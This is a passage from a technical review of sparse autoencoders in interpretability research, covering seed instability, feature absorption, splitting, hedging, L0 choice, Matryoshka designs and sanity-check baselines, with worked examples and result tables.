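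The SAEs retained some information about the original 20 features. Gerasimov and colleagues took inputs that activated exactly one unstable unit, added the reconstruction error to that unit's atom, and grouped the results into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the learned atoms were. The method requires knowing how many features to look for. When they put the new atoms into the SAE and retrained its encoder, reconstruction did not improve.

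They do not claim to have shown that every unstable unit in a real model arises this way.

### Curved concepts

Concepts that vary continuously may be one source of shared subspaces. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B for years, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along curves or curved surfaces, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls concept manifolds. A curve may span only two or three dimensions, but no single atom can represent it.

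An SAE can deal with such a curve in several ways:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of atoms spans the space that contains the curve. All of them are available for every point, and their activations work like coordinates.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers one stretch of the curve, and few are active together.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping atoms are active at each point, more than the space has dimensions.

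All three can reconstruct the curve well, but in each case two training runs can do so with different units. Under capture, the group of atoms may be able to rotate within its space. Under shattering, the boundaries between stretches can move, much as the four-unit ring can turn.

On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, TopK SAEs came closest to capture with about four active units and moved towards dilution with more. SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B were also diluted, whether they used L1, JumpReLU or one of three TopK variants. Reconstructing a concept well took many more units than its space has dimensions. To represent calendar years, most SAEs used some units for the decade and others for the last digit, each active for one year in every ten.

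This is a good reason to expect instability, but the experiments compare SAE designs rather than seeds, so they don't measure how much instability curved concepts cause. The unstable units in GPT-2 also don't look much like parts of curves. Their explanations are mostly about word fragments and capital letters, and a fragment such as "Tor" has no obvious place on a continuous scale.

Comparing the directions of atoms is a poor way to find units that represent one concept together, because units that cover different stretches of a curve can point in very different directions. The same study had more success looking for units that are active together, or that exclude each other, more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This method recovered the groups for temperature and colour without labels and found a previously unknown group related to uncertainty in scientific measurements.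 It becomes unreliable when units respond to several concepts at once.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another test of whether an SAE finds anything real is to train it on a network that hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. They scored the explanation of each SAE unit by how well a language model could use it to recognise the words that activate that unit.

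In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for random and trained networks overlapped. In the smallest, the random networks scored lower. Scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word occurred. Text is sparse, since any one word is rare, and they suggest that random layers may preserve that structure for the SAE to find. Units from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while units from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

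Retraining distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones much better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few units were stable, and this held across a wide range of cosine thresholds. Explanations of these units could still score highly. Stability is therefore evidence that a unit depends on something GPT-2 has learned, but a good explanation alone is not.

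This control used the TopK setup, but it would be especially informative for L1, whose units are almost all repeatable on the trained network. If they were equally repeatable on a random network, their repeatability would be evidence more about the penalty than about the model.

### Removing a unit and its match

Researchers often remove a unit to see what it does, so a useful match in a retrained SAE should have the same effect when removed. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The SAEs used ReLU units and an L1 penalty, and were trained with five seeds in each of three settings.

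To remove a unit, Li multiplied its activation by its atom, subtracted the result from the model's activations, and ran the remaining layers as usual. Li then did the same with the unit's match from another seed. If δ is the change that the first removal causes in the model's output and δ′ is the change from the second, the pair passes when

‖δ′ − δ‖² ≤ 0.25 ‖δ‖²

with both sides summed over 500 test images. A second change in the same direction but half as large would just pass. Each setting had 2,560 pairs.

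| Model and layer | Units per SAE | Active units per token | Both cosines above 0.7 | Same effect when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 79% | 70% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random atoms or when Li shuffled the matches among trained units, so the results in the table are far above chance.

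Every pair that passed had cosines above 0.7 for both its atoms and its encoder weights, but in the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with high cosines failed. Li also kept an SAE's atoms unchanged and swapped the encoder weights between units, which changed when the atoms were active. All 640 of these pairs failed. A comparison of atoms alone, such as the one across 96 GPT-2 runs, would have counted them as perfect matches.

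Comparing what two units add to the activations on the same images predicted the outcome better than comparing the units' directions. On the first set of test images, comparing what the units add was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for comparing directions.

The table also shows that an L1 penalty doesn't guarantee agreement. All of these SAEs had one, but in the setting with 552 active units only a fifth of the pairs had high cosines. Sparsity may not be the cause, since the three settings differ in several ways.

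Li also tried to reproduce a removal with several units from the other SAE, each with its own weight. Among pairs with low cosines, this worked at most 11 times in any setting. That result is what one would expect if unstable units share a subspace. Suppose one SAE has a unit for the diagonal of a plane and the other has units for the two axes. For the input (1, 0), removing the diagonal unit subtracts (0.5, 0.5). The vertical unit is inactive on this input, so no weighting of the two axis units can subtract the vertical part. An edit to a single unit may therefore have no equivalent in another run, even when both runs represent the same information.

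Li studied image models, so the percentages may be different for language models.

### Attempts to make the runs agree

Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAEs require every atom to be a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly away from these averages. On image models, this approach made SAEs about as stable as older dictionary-learning methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed its inputs about as well as ordinary SAEs.

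The restriction alone doesn't determine a single set of atoms. If the data are spread evenly around a circle, averages of data points can point in any direction, so the atoms are as free to rotate as before. In practice, the method builds its atoms from a much smaller fixed set of candidates, usually the centres of clusters in the data. If every run starts from the same candidates, the runs already partly agree before training. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), by Brzozowski and Chung, attributes the reported stability to initialisation and to how it was measured. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

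A different approach gives each unit a fixed rank. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, minimise the average of

Σ p(ℓ) · ‖x − x̂(ℓ)‖²

where x̂(ℓ) is the reconstruction from the first ℓ units alone and p(ℓ) is the weight given to that length. The first units have to be useful by themselves, so they can no longer trade places freely with later ones. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this with only a handful of lengths.

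Their theorem states that the best solution recovers the true atoms in order of frequency, provided that the sparse code is unique apart from the order of its units. Even if this were true, it would remove only the freedom to reorder units, which matching already removes. But the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two features with a dot product of 0.8 occur one at a time, always with strength 1, the first on 60% of inputs and the second on 40%. Let p be ½ for each of the two lengths. The true dictionary has no error with both units and an error of 0.4 with the first alone, so its loss is 0.2. A single unit that points between the two features and responds to every input has a lower loss, about 0.1.

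The experiments were more encouraging, but mixed. On artificial data with 100 atoms, the ordered SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true atoms, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Agreement between seeds rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma-2 2B, the ordered SAE's earliest units were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but its average stability over all 4,096 units was lower.

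Pooling keeps what different runs have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the 16,384 atoms that reappeared most often. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as the originals and had far fewer unstable units. It was slightly better at detecting known concepts with a single unit (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at removing misleading correlations (0.258 against 0.269).

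This shows that a dictionary can be both stable and accurate, at least for one layer of GPT-2, but producing it requires training several SAEs. The method selects atoms that reappear across runs and then counts how many reappear, so the measure of success is close to the selection rule. During the final training, some of the chosen atoms drifted towards directions that other runs seldom find. Those less stable directions evidently help with reconstruction, so selecting for stability leaves out something the SAE can use.

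## Errors that the sparsity penalty itself rewards

Retraining can't expose an error that the training objective rewards in every run, such as the mixed code that L1 selects for uniform sources. The objective can also reward errors in SAEs trained on language models, because the models' concepts are rarely independent. Every dog is an animal, for example, and some topics tend to come up together. An SAE can then get sparser codes or lower reconstruction error by merging concepts that the language model represents separately.

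### A general unit with exceptions

Suppose a language model represents "animal" by the direction (1, 0) and "dog" by (0, 1), both with strength 1. The SAE's input is then (1, 1) for a text about a dog and (1, 0) for a text about any other animal. A faithful dictionary has one atom for each direction. An alternative dictionary keeps the animal atom but replaces the dog atom with (0.71, 0.71), which points halfway between the two directions.

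| Input | Faithful code | L0 | L1 | Merged code | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other animal (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Dog (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1.414) | 1 | 1.414 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, but the merged one has a lower L0 and L1 on dogs. Its first unit still looks like an "animal" unit but does not activate on dogs. A ReLU encoder can easily do this with the weights (1, −1), which give an activation of 1 for other animals and 0 for dogs.

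Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this error feature absorption, because the specific unit absorbs the general feature. They let the dog atom take over a share δ of the animal direction and proved that the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ while the L1 falls. Their proof lets the dog atom grow longer, so the L1 on a dog drops from 2 to 1. With atoms of length one, it is

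1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which drops from 2 to 1.414. It falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so gradient descent can slide from the faithful dictionary to the merged one without crossing a barrier.

In a simulation with four perpendicular features, an L1 SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, more general one, the SAE merged the two and still recovered the rest. A BatchTopK SAE made the same error, because merging frees a place among the active units. This error, called absorption, was only partial when the general feature's strength varied, because a merged atom fixes the ratio between the two features. The general feature's unit then fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22 instead of 1.

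The inputs alone don't show which dictionary is right. If the true features were "dog" and "animal other than a dog", with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), the data would be exactly the same. The merged dictionary is wrong only if the language model uses the animal direction by itself, and testing that requires an experiment on the model.

### Words that begin with S

Chanin and his co-authors ran such an experiment with spelling. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that contained lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply, and they recorded the activations at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations. They compared the probe with the best-matching unit in each SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 units each.

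No SAE matched the probes. In sparse SAEs, the letter units were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. In denser SAEs, they missed fewer words but fired on more of the wrong words.

One SAE at layer 3 had a unit for words that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). It fired on most such words but not on "short", where a unit for that word fired instead. The "short" unit's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main unit's, but its activation was about five times as large. It therefore contributed about as much along that direction as the main unit normally does.

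Setting the "short" unit to zero sharply lowered the model's preference for the letter S, while zeroing any other unit had little effect. Zeroing the "short" unit no longer had a significant effect once the probe's direction had been deleted from its atom. This is strong evidence that the model uses the general direction even where the general unit is inactive.

The team then measured how often this happens. A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies its letter correctly, all the main units for that letter are inactive, and removing one other unit, which points partly along the probe's direction, has by far the largest effect. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, wider and sparser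 SAEs had higher rates.

This count is probably too low, because it leaves out words where the main unit fires weakly or where several units share the absorbed direction. It also stops at layer 17 of Gemma, after which the model has already copied the letter to a later position in the text. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a newer version of the count to GPT-2. This version needs no removal experiment and counts a word if one other unit supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction.

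### Larger dictionaries, narrower units

If an SAE has enough units, it can learn a separate unit for dogs, cats, horses and every other animal, each merging the general animal feature with the specific one. The general animal unit then becomes redundant and disappears, which is called feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) traces this in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 units had one that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 units, the corresponding unit no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own unit.

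Splitting doesn't require a hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes that combine freely. Six units, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time. If there are instead nine units, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one has to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine units, although colour and shape are independent.

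Under some conditions, a general atom wins instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider specific features that each consist of a shared direction plus a part of their own with length α. When k of them are present, coding each one separately costs λk under an L0 penalty. A single general atom costs λ plus an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With α = 1, the threshold for λ is 2 when two features are present at once and 1.25 when five are. If only one is present at a time, no λ is high enough, which fits the examples of splitting above. Zhang et al. also use "absorption" for the case where the general atom replaces the specific ones, although there the specific features vanish.

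On artificial data, trained TopK SAEs switched within one active unit of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for Pythia-160M, atom directions for families of related nouns followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. These correlations come from families that were not used to design the measure, but they don't test when units fire.

### Are the units canonical?

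Leask et al. call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken down further. They tested completeness by "stitching", or copying units from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a unit lowers the reconstruction error, the unit carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

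The study used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 units. In the SAE with 1,536 units, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, and adding such units to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Where that unit was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. Some of the 657 may result more from random initialization than from dictionary size, since many units in one SAE also lack a close counterpart in another of equal size.

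A meta-SAE is a second SAE trained on the atoms of a first to test whether they break down further. One meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE, described each atom with about four of its own 2,304 units. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into units for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given the descriptions of an atom's units, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

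This is good evidence that many atoms are mixtures. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance among the atoms, and its training rewards merging just as any other SAE's does, so its own units may be mixtures too. Leask et al. conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and advise choosing one to suit the task.

One can also see splitting as a record of real structure. Chanin et al. found an SAE with one unit for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a small l. They don't regard this as a problem, because both units are easy to find and either level of detail can be useful. They also suggest using absorption to recover hierarchies. In the dog example, the dog atom contains the animal direction, and the animal unit's encoder has a negative weight on the dog direction. Together, these show which feature is more general.

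This defence works for a clean split. With absorption, the dictionary still contains the information, but someone who uses the "animal" unit as a detector will miss dogs without any warning.

### Too few units

Absorption requires a unit for each of the two features. When the dictionary is too small for that, the reconstruction loss produces a different error, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging.

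Take two perpendicular features, A and B, and a single unit that fires with activation 1 exactly when A is present. To minimise the squared error, the decoder's offset must equal the average input when the unit is silent. The atom must equal the average input when the unit is active, minus that offset. Before any rescaling, the atom is therefore

A + (p₁ − p₀)B

where p₁ is the chance of B when A is present and p₀ is the chance of B when A is absent.

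| Relation between the features | p₁ | p₀ | Amount of B in the atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| B occurs only with A | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 |

SAEs trained with one unit in these four situations showed the same pattern. In the second situation, the unit contained about a quarter as much of B as of A. This is slightly more than the formula gives because the encoder had also mixed in B.

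A stronger L1 penalty fixed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated, where a mixed unit also fires on inputs that contain B alone. In the second situation, B never occurs alone, so mixing doesn't make the unit fire more often. In the fourth, mixing gives the unit a negative weight on B, which can't make it fire more often either.

To look for hedging in language models, the team added 64 units to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old atom had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own unit, it should lose that part. They measured how much further the old atoms moved along the new atoms' directions than along random ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it remained with 65,536. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs. In one case, the new unit responded to style sheet links in web pages, and the old atom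 that lost the most belonged to a unit for "rel", an attribute used in those links.

### Too few active units

An SAE can have a unit for every feature and still mix features if too few units may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average of 2 were active at once (the true L0). One feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started at the correct dictionary moved away from it during training. The atoms for the other four features each took on some of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

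In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had 4.88. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their error at equal L0, which can therefore favour the wrong dictionary.

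Too high an L0 also caused units to mix features, but many units stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training gave the right features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong. Negative correlations may be most harmful in language, where most topics exclude one another. A unit for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, and using that unit to steer a model could push the activations in a meaningless direction.

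Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking for mixing by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms, which doesn't require knowing the true features. Mixed atoms share components, so the average should rise as mixing gets worse. On the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built from a few SAE units worked best near that same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

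The check is better at ruling out a very low L0 than at finding the best one, because the curve can be almost flat over a wide range. Drawing the curve also requires a series of SAEs. The artificial features were perpendicular, so the correct atoms were bound to have the lowest similarity. A language model's true features may overlap, in which case the dictionary with the lowest average similarity may not be the right one.

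### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and his co-authors designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent splitting and absorption. The units are arranged in nested groups, and each group must reconstruct the input alone. The dog example shows why this helps. Suppose 25% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a dog, and the first group contains only the animal unit. That group's average squared error is then:

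| First unit | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Absorbed: silent on dogs | 0.10 |
| Faithful: fires on every animal | 0.05 |
| Hedged: fires on every animal, with 0.2 of "dog" in its atom | 0.04 |

The nested loss discourages absorption because absorption doubles this error. But hedging lowers the error, because the first group is effectively a very small SAE.

On artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann et al. found that the general units of a Matryoshka SAE kept firing when specific features were present, while those of an ordinary SAE stopped firing. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 40 active units, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption, and their atoms were less similar to one another. They were also better at detecting concepts and at removing chosen ones, but they explained slightly less of the variance and took somewhat longer to train.

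*Feature Hedging* proposes weighting the groups to balance absorption against hedging. Absorption subtracts specific features from the general unit's encoder and hedging adds them, so the two effects can cancel at the right weight. On data with one general and three specific features, giving the inner group a quarter of its normal weight produced an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger group beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks. Higher inner weights worked better on one test, which measured the removal of misleading correlations. No single set of weights can balance every pair of features, because the right balance depends on how often the two features occur together.

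### Known features, random baselines and simple probes

The most realistic test against known features is *SynthSAEBench*, which builds its inputs from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of the features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies up to three levels deep, and others are correlated. The SAEs have only 4,096 units because real SAEs probably also have fewer units than a language model has features. With L0 between 15 and 45, Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best despite their poor reconstruction, but no design recovered them perfectly.

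Some SAEs pick atoms one at a time by matching pursuit, as *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does for hierarchical features. These SAEs reconstructed the inputs well but fitted the accidental overlaps between features instead of the features themselves. So a more powerful encoder can make a wrong dictionary look better, even though it should also help when the dictionary is correct.

For real language models, the usual scores are a weak substitute for known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which they constrained the atoms or activation patterns to random values.

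| Test | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well explanations fit the units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour through units | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The near ties mean that a good score on these tests can't show that an SAE has found the right features, though they don't prove that trained SAEs have learned nothing.

Linear probes are a harder standard for SAEs to meet. *Feature Hedging* cites two studies in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and in one of them probes did better even with very few training examples. Probes have the advantage of labelled data, which SAEs don't use. At least part of the shortfall comes from the SAEs, because they also detect features poorly on *SynthSAEBench*, where every feature is a single direction by design. The language model may also contribute, since its concepts may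 not correspond to single directions.
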